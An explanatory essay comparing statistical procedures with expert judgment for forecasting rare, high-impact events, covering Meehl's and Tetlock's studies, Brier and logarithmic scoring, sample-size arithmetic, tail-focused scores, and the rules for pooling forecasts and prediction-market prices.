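# Systematic Measurement versus Expert Judgment in Forecasting Rare, High-Impact Events

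## What is being compared, and what counts as a tail outcome?

One of the oldest disputes in forecasting research is whether an explicit procedure predicts better than a knowledgeable person. The procedure may be a statistical model, a trend line, a market price or an average of many people's probability estimates. The person is a specialist, such as an economist or a country analyst, who has studied a subject for years and reasons from how it works. Researchers have compared the two on everyday outcomes, such as student grades, since before the Second World War, and most of the evidence favors the procedure. The dispute is much harder to settle for events that are both unlikely and very consequential, such as a coup or a market collapse, because there are few past cases on which to judge the forecasts.

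During a long study of expert forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists whether Canada would break up. Many thought it would because they expected Quebec to secede, according to a New Yorker review by Louis Menand that Swanson (2005) quotes in *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting*. Those specialists based their forecast on an argument. A clerk who knows nothing about Quebec could instead count how often rich democracies have split up within a given decade. If the clerk found 2 cases in 100 (an invented count), the forecast would be 2%.

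Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in the October 1995 referendum, so the fact that Canada is still one country is weak evidence that the clerk was the better forecaster. An event's failure to occur is compatible with a forecast of either 2% or 40%. Determining which forecaster is better requires many cases and a way to score the forecasts.

### Three ways to arrive at a forecast

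The clerk's 2% is about the simplest kind of forecast from data. More complex ones fit a model or trend line to past figures, and anyone who runs the calculation gets the same answer.

"Systematic measurement" also refers to a quite different method. People think about a question however they like, but they must state a probability, and the question has written rules for what counts as yes. Somebody then scores the answers and combines them by a fixed rule. This method does not restrict how people use their judgment, but it handles the resulting forecasts systematically. Prediction markets are one example. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, the price combines their opinions, and traders are scored by the money they lose when they are wrong.

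Expert judgment here means a specialist's own assessment that nobody scores or pools. It is usually a causal story, often with no probability attached. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* gives the example of Tunisia, where a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in December 2010 and the protests that followed drove out the president within a month. A Middle East expert could well have called Tunisia a powder keg that autumn, but could also have said so the year before, and for decades before that. Without a date or odds, nothing that happened could have counted against the claim. Even hedged forecasts have this problem. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context.

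It is easy to confuse the three methods and credit one with another's success. Suppose a panel whose forecasts are scored and averaged predicts coups better than a lone analyst on television. That is evidence for scoring and averaging, but not about whether a regression on past coups would do well. The panel may also consist entirely of country specialists, in which case the comparison is more between ways of using knowledge than between people with and without it.

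### Base rates, and a score worked by hand

The clerk's figure is a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The set of past cases the clerk chose to count is called the reference class. Rich democracies in general give a low number. Federations in which a province has already scheduled a vote on leaving would give a much higher one, from far fewer cases. The data don't determine which class Canada belongs to, so even this most mechanical of forecasts depends on judgment. For unlikely events, that judgment can easily change the answer by a factor of ten.

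Two separate qualities make a set of probability forecasts good. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events a forecaster puts at 5%, about 5% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The usual single measure, the Brier score, is sensitive to both. For each question, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and square the result. Then average over the questions:

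Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (The meteorologist Glenn Brier's original version of 1950 adds up the squares for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure on a yes-or-no question. Published scores come in both versions.)

In this invented example, three forecasters predict whether each of five countries will have a coup within the year. Only country D has one.

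| Country | Coup? | Clerk | Careful specialist | Bold specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 20% | 5% | 90% |
| B | no | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| C | no | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| D | yes | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| E | no | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.160** | **0.043** | **0.170** |

The clerk's squared errors are 0.04 for each of the four quiet countries and 0.64 for country D. They add up to 0.80, for an average of 0.16. The clerk is perfectly calibrated, since one country in five did have a coup, but has no discrimination, because every country got the same forecast. The bold specialist gave the real coup 80% and could be known for that forecast for years. But the false alarm about country A adds 0.81 to the bold specialist's sum, which makes the final score slightly worse than the clerk's. The careful specialist has by far the best score, despite giving country D a lower probability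 than the bold specialist did.

Five questions are far too few to establish any of this, though. If the one coup had happened in A instead of D, the ranking would reverse, with the bold specialist scoring 0.13, the clerk still 0.16 and the careful specialist 0.263. When events are rare, a single one can reverse the ranking even on a much longer list of questions.

### Rare with a record, and rare without one

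A tail outcome is an event that would have large consequences and that a forecaster gives a probability of about 10% or less. The label therefore depends on the forecaster. The end of Canada was a tail outcome for the clerk but not for the specialists who expected Quebec to leave.

Some tail outcomes have many precedents. Large earthquakes are rare in any one place, but seismologists have long catalogues of them. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock rate our estimates of earthquake probabilities as far better than those for recessions or revolutions. Still, nobody can predict the time and place of an earthquake, and even the probabilities can be badly wrong for the most extreme ones. An earthquake as strong as the one that struck Japan in 2011 was a surprise in that location.

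Revolutions, and secessions from rich democracies, have few precedents, so a forecast depends mostly on the choice of reference class. Other events have no precedent. The obvious example is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. With no past cases to count, a forecaster has to borrow a looser class (earlier technologies, perhaps), extrapolate a trend beyond its observed range, or rely on the kind of causal argument that the Quebec specialists made. Success in forecasting earthquakes is poor evidence about such forecasts. How bad an event would be is a separate question, because some quantities are fat-tailed, with rare extremes large enough to dominate the average.

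### Why anyone expects the procedure to win

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, started the modern argument over clinical versus statistical prediction with a short book in 1954. In clinical prediction, a professional reviews a person's file, perhaps interviews them, and makes a judgment. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines the data. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's main passages.

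The studies are modest. In one, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen by putting two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The university's counselors, most of whom had doctorates, used the same two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The equation's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 and 0.70 in the two groups of students, and the counselors' at 0.35 and 0.69. The differences were not significant, so the extra information gave the counselors no measurable advantage.

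A study of 1,000 parole cases in Illinois comes closer to forecasting bad events. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used a simple formula that counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner pointed toward success or failure. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, slightly better than the formula's 76%. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the formula, even though they could set doubtful cases aside, which should have helped them. The formula's advantage in predicting failure is encouraging for the use of formulas to forecast disasters, but failure on parole is not rare.

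Meehl was cautious about these results. Some of the equations were tested on the same people whose data had been used to set their weights, and the reader learns little about how skilled the clinicians were. In all but one of the studies, the predicted outcome was success in training or schooling, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis.

Later, larger evidence points the same way. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were near ties. Meehl later said that no more than 5% of the studies favored the clinician, which is slightly more favorable to the formulas than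 these figures. The average margin is modest, but a formula that only matches the clinicians still has an advantage, because it costs almost nothing to run.

One of the cases in Meehl's book suggests why a crude formula does so well. Skilled judges read interview records and rated several factors in each. A rough index built from their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the outcome in a fresh sample of 47 people. The same judges also made overall predictions from the same interviews, but those predictions had no validity, and the judges did not even agree with one another. They could evidently recognize the factors that mattered but could not combine them consistently, and the index replaced only that last step.

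### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best example in favor of expert judgment. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, so a person who knows about this one should overrule it.

This argument is logically sound, but it doesn't establish how often people who think they have spotted a broken leg are right. In a study of 543 college freshmen that Pollock also excerpts, eleven of fourteen counselors predicted grades less accurately than a two-variable equation, and the other three beat it by margins that were not statistically significant. Counselors who saw the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to be less accurate than the equation, though this result was only borderline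 significant.

The broken-leg example matters more for tail outcomes, because a specialist who predicts an unlikely disaster is nearly always claiming that there is a special reason to set aside the low base rate. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. To raise those to even odds, the specialist needs evidence that is 49 times as likely to appear when a break-up is coming as when it is not. A scheduled referendum with tied polls might be that strong, but a discontented province is not, since there are always plenty of those and most of them don't break away. With so few past break-ups, neither the specialist nor a statistician can estimate the ratio well, whereas a counselor can at least check last year's predictions against last year's grades.

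### Experts on world affairs

Tetlock's own study extended the comparison to politics and economics. It began in the mid-1980s, ran for almost 20 years and became the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, the participants typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided probability among three possible futures, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock and colleagues report that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. Menand puts the number at 82,361, which fits a count of three probabilities per question.

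The lowest benchmark, the "dart-throwing chimpanzee" that made the study famous, gave each possible future a 33% chance. The average expert was slightly more accurate than this benchmark but slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock report in the Cato Unbound essay that formal statistical models were the most accurate of all. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

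Retellings have made this result sound worse than it was. The World Bank blog post *(Not) predicting the future* repeats Menand's line that people who study the world for a living are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". Tetlock and Gardner reject that reading. The average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not on all of them. Experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy fell toward chance at three to five years. The average also hides a difference between experts who forced every case into one big idea ("hedgehogs"), who did worse than random guessing, and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them ("foxes"), who did better than guessing and sometimes matched the extrapolation rules. The study also gave experts little incentive to try hard, since they were anonymous and had no prize to win.

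The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimpanzees, Tetlock's image for random guessing. Tetlock left out what he called "dumb questions", on which experts would have looked very good, and he sorted the answers into sensible ranges in advance, so random guessing could not produce an absurd prediction. The only laypeople in the study, Berkeley psychology undergraduates, did worse than both the experts and random guessing.

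Caplan's complaint matters especially for tail outcomes, because they are the kind of answer that looks absurd in advance. Most of the time experts will rightly say such an outcome has "no chance" and score very well, but occasionally one happens. Tetlock did ask about a few dramatic possibilities, such as the break-up of Canada, but questions that split GDP growth into three ranges measure skill at telling one ordinary year from another.

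Nearly all the evidence that leads people to expect systematic procedures to beat expert judgment has the same gap, in that it mostly leaves out tail events. Grades and parole outcomes are common events with long records. Gardner and Tetlock praise the statistical models but then warn that such models tend to work well for a time and then fail, and they mention recessions and revolutions. Even the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later and much more successful experiment in scoring and pooling forecasts, mostly avoided tail events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

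## Can accuracy on rare events be measured?

In the coup table, moving the one coup from country D to country A reversed the forecasters' ranking. Adding more questions makes such reversals less likely, and simple algebra shows how many questions are needed.

### How many questions separate two forecasters

Suppose two people answer the same n yes-or-no questions. The questions are independent of one another, and every event has the same true probability, p. The better forecaster always answers p and the rival always answers q. On each question, the better forecaster's lead in Brier score is

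lead = (q − outcome)² − (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average lead works out at (p − q)². Luck scatters the lead around that average with a standard deviation of 2|p − q|·√(p(1 − p)), and averaging over n questions divides the scatter by √n. For the average lead to be z standard errors above zero, the list needs

n = (2z·√(p(1 − p)) / |p − q|)²

questions. With z = 2, the better forecaster finishes ahead about 98 times in 100.

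If the true probability is 70% and the rival says 60%, settling the disagreement takes n = (4 × 0.458 / 0.1)², or about 340 questions. If the true probability is 1% and the rival says 0.1%, it takes n = (4 × 0.0995 / 0.009)², or about 2,000. That is six times as many questions, even though the second pair of probabilities differs by a factor of ten. If the rival says 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the number rises to more than 6,000.

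A list of 2,000 such questions produces about 20 events, and the number of events matters most. If both probabilities fall tenfold, to 0.1% and 0.01%, the list must grow to about 20,000 questions to produce 20 events.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 380 yes-or-no questions from four years of the Good Judgment Project. At that pace, 2,000 questions would take 21 years, and all of them would have to concern 1% events. The list of 20,000 would take about 210 years. Election models are even slower to evaluate, because presidential elections come only once every four years. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers) describes critics as believing that we may have to wait centuries to learn who is well calibrated on tail outcomes, and this arithmetic supports them.

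### The logarithmic score

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between the two forecasters when a rare event happens. The one who said 1% gets a squared error of 0.980, and the one who said 0.1% gets 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, separates them much more. The 1% forecast scores −4.6 and the 0.1% forecast scores −6.9. With this score, about 1,070 questions are enough to tell 1% from 0.1% when 1% is right.

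Suppose one forecaster always says 1%, another always says 0.1%, and the true rate is 1%. Which of them scores better depends only on how many of the events happen. Under the Brier score, the 1% forecaster wins if more than 0.55% of the events happen, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, the threshold is 0.39%. That is further below the true rate, so it takes more luck for the 0.1% forecaster to come out ahead under the logarithmic score.

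The lower break-even point has a cost if the low forecaster is the one who is right. With only 200 questions, the 0.1% forecaster wins on the Brier score if there are no events or one, but wins on the logarithmic score only if there are none. This table gives the chance that the 0.1% forecaster finishes ahead:

| True probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
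| 1% | 40% | 13% |

On a list of 200 questions, a respectable size for a tournament, a forecaster who understates a risk tenfold still has a 40% chance of a better Brier score than one who estimates it correctly.

The logarithmic score also has a practical problem, because a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. In the Good Judgment data, 19% of the forecasts were 0% or 100%, and Friedman and colleagues had to change these to 1% and 99% before they could compute the score. After that change, forecasts of "never" and "one in a hundred" get the same score.

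### Why "no" looks like skill

A forecaster who answers 0% to a long list of questions about events that each have a 1% chance of happening will get a Brier score of about 0.0100. A calibrated forecaster who answers 1% each time will get 0.0099. Both scores are much better than the 0.093 averaged by the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, but only because the superforecasters had much harder questions. Brier scores from different lists of questions are not comparable.

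A forecaster can be highly accurate on rare events by always predicting that they won't happen. In 1884 John Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps reported that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts had been right. He would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast "no tornado". A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is highly accurate but almost useless. A rule of predicting no change also did well in a 2022 tournament on existential risks.

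The guide also describes the opposite case, where it may make sense to issue too many warnings on purpose because missing an event, such as fog at an airport, has serious consequences. Doing so makes the forecaster's squared-error score much worse, so useful warnings can earn a bad score. A forecaster can avoid this conflict by stating an honest probability, such as 5%, and letting the airport decide how to respond.

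### Questions that fail together

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but disasters tend to come in groups. Suppose the 2,000 questions ask whether each of 20 countries will default on its debt in each of 100 years. The chance is 1% per country per year, but a global crisis can hit many countries at once, so that one default raises the chance for each of the others that year to about 21%. That is a correlation of 0.2. With m questions in each group and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of questions is

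n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here that is 2,000 / 4.8, or about 420. To get back to the strength of 2,000 independent questions, the list would need 9,600.

Large tournaments also produce far fewer independent observations than forecasts. The Good Judgment data contain 888,328 forecasts, but many come from different people answering the same question, or from one person updating an earlier answer. Friedman and colleagues therefore treated the question as their unit of analysis, which left them with 380 observations. The number of independent observations may be even lower, since a single crisis can decide several questions.

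### Looking only at the disasters

If the public checks forecasts of rare disasters only after one happens, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster all the time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with two cases. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though higher courts later cleared the scientists.

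Their simulation shows how badly this can go wrong. They drew 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. Another knows nothing and always states the long-run average. An "extremist" takes the informed forecast and adds 2.5 to it every time, which is a huge error on a scale where only 5% of outcomes exceed 1.64. The table gives the mean squared error of each:

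| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores ten times worse than the informed forecaster overall but best on the extreme cases. Those outcomes were extreme largely because of their unpredictable part, which no forecaster could honestly have included. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part large enough, the effect disappeared, so the dilemma is worst where little can be predicted, as with earthquakes and recessions.

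The same thing happened in a comparison of four statistical models using real data on U.S. growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that scored best over all quarters scored worse than a simpler one on the tenth of quarters with the lowest growth. For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast more accurately a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense because forecasting further ahead should be harder.

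A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but they stop being proper once an evaluator selects cases by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that even sorting all the cases by outcome and evaluating each group separately biases the results. Sorting by forecast avoids this bias, so an evaluator can check a forecaster's low probabilities by collecting every forecast of 5% or less, including those for events that never happened, and counting how many of the events did.

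### Scores built for the tail

Statisticians have tried to focus on extremes while avoiding this problem. One approach applies when a forecaster gives a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as rainfall. A threshold-weighted score adds up the Brier scores for "less than 10 mm", "less than 20 mm" and so on, giving more weight to the high thresholds or counting only those. It still includes the dry days, so it penalizes anyone who keeps predicting floods when no flood comes. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this put the extremist back in last place, with a score of 0.575, but it barely separated the informed forecaster (0.018) from the one who knew only the long-run distribution (0.019).

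It also fails when the sample contains few extremes. In another experiment, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 observations from a distribution with a fat upper tail and compared a thin-tailed forecast with a better one, halfway between the thin tail and the truth. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores identified the better forecast less often, and two of the three increasingly favored the thin-tailed one. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave the lowest probability to the region beyond it wins automatically, which is the "always no" problem again. Overall, the weighted scores were little better than the ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad.

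Tests of tail calibration check whether outcomes beyond a high threshold were as frequent, and as large, as the forecasts implied. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that a forecast can pass the standard calibration checks and still be miscalibrated in the tail, or the other way round. For example, a flood model could be right about ordinary wet weeks for decades and be far off on the once-a-century flood. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) constructs mathematical examples of such forecasts. But the tests need outcomes beyond the threshold, and a record with only one great flood contains few of them.

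For plain yes-or-no warnings, Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, start from the fact that the usual measures become useless as events get rarer. In six years of rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland, the share of events that the forecasts caught (the hit rate, H) fell toward zero as the rainfall threshold rose, and so did the share of non-events with a false alarm (F). Their extremal dependence index measures how fast performance declines:

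EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

On the extremal dependence index (EDI), random warnings score 0 and perfect ones score 1. In one published example, a system catches 55 of 100 events and gives 45 false alarms in 900 quiet cases. Its hit rate H is therefore 0.55 and its false alarm rate F is 0.05, which gives an index of 0.67. If events become three times as common while H and F stay the same, the index doesn't change, whereas an older score drops from 0.59 to 0.34. Anyone could also get full marks on the older score by forecasting the event every time. A symmetric version of the index, SEDI, adds terms for 1 − F and 1 − H and treats events and non-events alike.

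For the heaviest rain, the Scottish forecasts got about two-thirds on the older score. At that level, the number of successful warnings falls about 16-fold when an event becomes ten times rarer, compared with 100-fold for guesswork.

Tetlock and colleagues mention SEDI as a possible tool for judging forecasts of tail risks. Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting the forecasts before calculating it, so that the number of warnings equals the number of events. This removes any information about whether the forecaster's probabilities were generally too high or too low, so the index measures discrimination but not calibration. It is also noisy in small samples. If a system catches two of five events in 500 cases, the older score is about 0.67, and by their error formula the true value could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 1.

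### Can people tell small probabilities apart?

Even a perfect score would be of little use if people could not distinguish between 1% and 0.1%. The best large-scale evidence on fine distinctions comes from the rounding study by Friedman and colleagues. They rounded each Good Judgment forecast to the middle of a wider range and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. If a forecaster's 3% and 12% mean different things, rounding both to 7% should worsen the scores.

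When the probability scale is divided into seven equal ranges, the lowest runs from 0% to 14%. Rounding forecasts in this range to 7% made the superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For all forecasters together, scores were 3.4% worse on average, but the median improved by 0.5%, and by 7.5% on the logarithmic score. Most people's very low forecasts were apparently too low often enough that replacing them with 7% did not worsen their scores.

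The superforecasters' 86% increase in error is relative to a very small base. When an event does not happen, rounding a 1% forecast up to 7% multiplies the squared error by 49 but adds only 0.0048 to it. The study also provides little evidence about accuracy at very low probabilities. The average superforecaster's answers supported about 11 distinct levels, each about nine percentage points wide. This is a cautious estimate, and because the levels are equally wide, it cannot show whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a method better suited to testing this, which converts the probabilities to odds before rounding.

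Many of the low forecasts were probably not about tail outcomes, because the tournament's questions started in the 10%-to-90% range. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the U.S. intelligence agency in charge wanted to avoid both hopeless and trivial questions. A question that starts at 30% can fall to 2% as its deadline approaches and nothing has happened. About one in eight forecasts was a near-certainty made in a question's last two weeks. Knowing that a leader will probably survive another ten days is a different skill from estimating that a war has a 2% chance of starting next year.

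Tetlock and colleagues say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how rare events must be before this happens. By their rough figures, superforecasters who catch half of the events raise false alarms on 16% of the non-events, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. If that skill carried over unchanged to 1,000 possible disasters of which 10 happen, the superforecasters would catch five and raise about 158 false alarms.

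Experiments on eliciting low probabilities suggest that the wording of a question can affect answers more than the respondent's knowledge does. The organizers of the 2022 existential-risk tournament also surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages typically gave a few percent. The median was 1 in 15 million among people who answered in odds after seeing examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Experts and superforecasters may be less swayed, since they have thought about such numbers before, but that survey didn't test them.

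People retain some sense of scale. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalyzes eleven sets of estimates of how common 41 causes of death are, whose true frequencies span five orders of magnitude. Its models suggest that with as much noise as these estimates contain, the rough location of a belief can be recovered but finer detail cannot. The paper treats this amount of noise as an upper limit, since recalling death rates is harder than comparing one's own beliefs.

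Changing the form of the question may help somewhat. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares asking for the probability that a value falls within a given range with asking for a quantile, such as the casualty figure that has a 5% chance of being exceeded. In its simulations, it took fewer quantile questions than probability questions to measure a forecaster's skill. Quantile questions only work for quantities, however, not for one-off events like a coup.

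Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, say that whether top forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001% is an open empirical question. They planned to check whether forecasters' tiny probabilities contradict one another, and to test comparisons with familiar risks such as lightning. They also planned to have people forecast events in simulated worlds, where the experimenters know the true probability and can check a forecast of 0.001% against it without waiting for the event.

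## What does combining forecasts do to small probabilities?

Checking whether one person's 0.1% forecasts are accurate takes thousands of questions, so a natural response is to combine many people's forecasts. This often helps, as it did in the 2022 existential-risk tournament, where the median forecast was more accurate than the typical participant's. When probabilities are small, though, the result depends heavily on the rule for combining them.

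Averaging works because people make different mistakes. Suppose five engineers each estimate the chance that a dam will fail this year, and each is typically off by a factor of ten, some too high and some too low. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates on a logarithmic scale cuts the typical error to a factor of about 2.8. But the engineers may all have used the same rainfall records, and if those records happen to cover a dry century, all five will underestimate the risk. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has

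variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ² is the variance of a single estimate. Adding engineers shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, five engineers will typically be off by a factor of about 6, and a thousand engineers by a factor of about 5. Correlations are probably high for rare events, since there are few past cases and everyone studies the same ones.

### One dam, five forecasts

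Say the engineers' forecasts are 20%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Their mean is 5.2% and their median is 1%. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, turns each probability into odds (1 to 4, 1 to 19, 1 to 99, 1 to 999 and 1 to 9,999), multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root. That gives odds of about 1 to 150, or 0.66%. Some forecasters then "extremize" the result, or push it away from 50%. Squaring the odds, for example, lowers it to about 0.0045%.

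The last column applies the same rules to five forecasts near 50%:

| Rule | 20%, 5%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% | 70%, 60%, 55%, 50%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2% | 55% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 2.0% | 55% |
| Median | 1% | 55% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66% | 55.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, squared | 0.0045% | 60.3% |

The choice of rule hardly matters for forecasts near 50% unless one extremizes. For the dam, the highest combined probability is more than a thousand times the lowest. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $52 million under the first rule and about $45,000 under the last.

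The right rule depends on what the engineers know. The mean suits a case where one of them has the right model of the dam and nobody knows which. Each has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the 20% forecast alone adds four percentage points to the combined forecast, whatever the others forecast. The median and the trimmed mean suit engineers who all have the same information but sometimes make mistakes, such as misplacing a decimal point. However, both rules also discard a high forecast from an engineer who is the only one to have seen a crack.

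The geometric mean of odds treats the forecasts as noisy readings of the same evidence, so one that is ten times too high cancels another that is ten times too low. It is sensitive to the lowest forecasts. For example, if the most confident engineer says 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the pooled figure drops from 0.66% to 0.27%, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. A single forecast of 0% makes the pooled figure zero, a practical problem because tournament forecasters often give that answer.

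### When extremizing backfires

Extremizing assumes that the forecasters have different pieces of evidence. If five inspectors each find a separate sign of weakness in a dam and each puts the chance of failure at 70%, someone who knew about all five signs should be far more confident than 70%. If the odds were even before the inspections and the signs are fully independent, the combined probability is 98.6%.

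*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this as one reason for extremizing. The other is that random errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. A person who should say 1% can be too high by 20 points but too low by only one, so errors pull the mean toward 50%. The median doesn't have this second problem, and arguably neither does the geometric mean of odds, so they need less correction.

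The trouble in the tail is the starting point. A more general version of the formula is

pooled odds = starting odds × (average odds / starting odds)^a

where the average is the geometric mean. The exponent a is 1 if the forecasters share all their evidence and rises to the number of forecasters if they share none. Squaring the odds sets a to 2 and the starting odds to even. But no engineer begins by assuming a 50% chance that a dam will fail this year. Suppose all five began from a base rate of 0.1%. Their average of 0.66% then means that, on balance, they found signs of danger, and the same exponent should raise the forecast to about 4.3%. The usual version lowers it to 0.0045%, which is less than any of the five engineers said.

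Extremizing can therefore push a warning in the wrong direction. The right starting point and the amount of evidence the forecasters share cannot be determined from the forecasts alone.

### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives better forecasters more weight. Each expert gives a range of values for the quantity of interest, usually as 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The experts also answer "seed" questions from their field, often about ten, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. Experts get more weight if they are well calibrated on the seed questions and give narrow ranges, and those with very poor calibration can get none. The organizers then take a weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

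Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance weighting on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The gain came from narrower ranges, while calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights. That trade-off is doubtful for tail outcomes, where the main danger is a range that is too narrow, though it may be a good one for estimating quantities such as next year's fish catch.

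The seed questions also provide little evidence about the tail, because with ten of them a perfectly calibrated expert should expect only one answer outside the 5th-to-95th percentile range. Yet the weights strongly affect the combined probability. In the dam example, giving half the weight to the engineer who said 20% raises the mean to 10.8%, and giving that engineer none lowers it to 1.5%.

### Market prices near zero

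A prediction market pools opinions without anyone choosing a formula, since people who bet more have more influence on the price. For unlikely events, the price is often too high, a pattern that betting researchers have known about since the 1940s and call the favorite-longshot bias. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 contracts on the American exchange Kalshi in *Makers and Takers* and found that cheap ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. Jon Becker analyzed 72.1 million Kalshi trades in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* and found that contracts trading at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time. People who bought "yes" at 1 cent lost 41% on average, which implies a true chance of about 0.6%.

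The evidence from Polymarket, a larger market, is less consistent. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, but the margin of error runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The loss shrinks to 6% if every market counts equally, and becomes a 4% gain if every event counts equally (one election can contain dozens of markets, one for each candidate). Per dollar spent, long shots lost 46% in politics and 72% in finance but gained 25% in weather.

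An automated analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Polymarket's longshots are underpriced, not overpriced* (2026), found the opposite bias in 1,024 heavily traded markets with prices below 10% a week before they closed. The average price was 1.12%, but 2.44% of the events happened. That is only 25 events, and the stated margin of error treats the events as independent. Still, because the results conflict, nobody can correct a 2% price by applying a standard discount.

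Fees distort cheap contracts most, since a half-cent fee is 1% of the price of a 50-cent contract but 50% of the price of a 1-cent one. But fees can't fully explain the losses on long shots, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found them in markets without reported fees.

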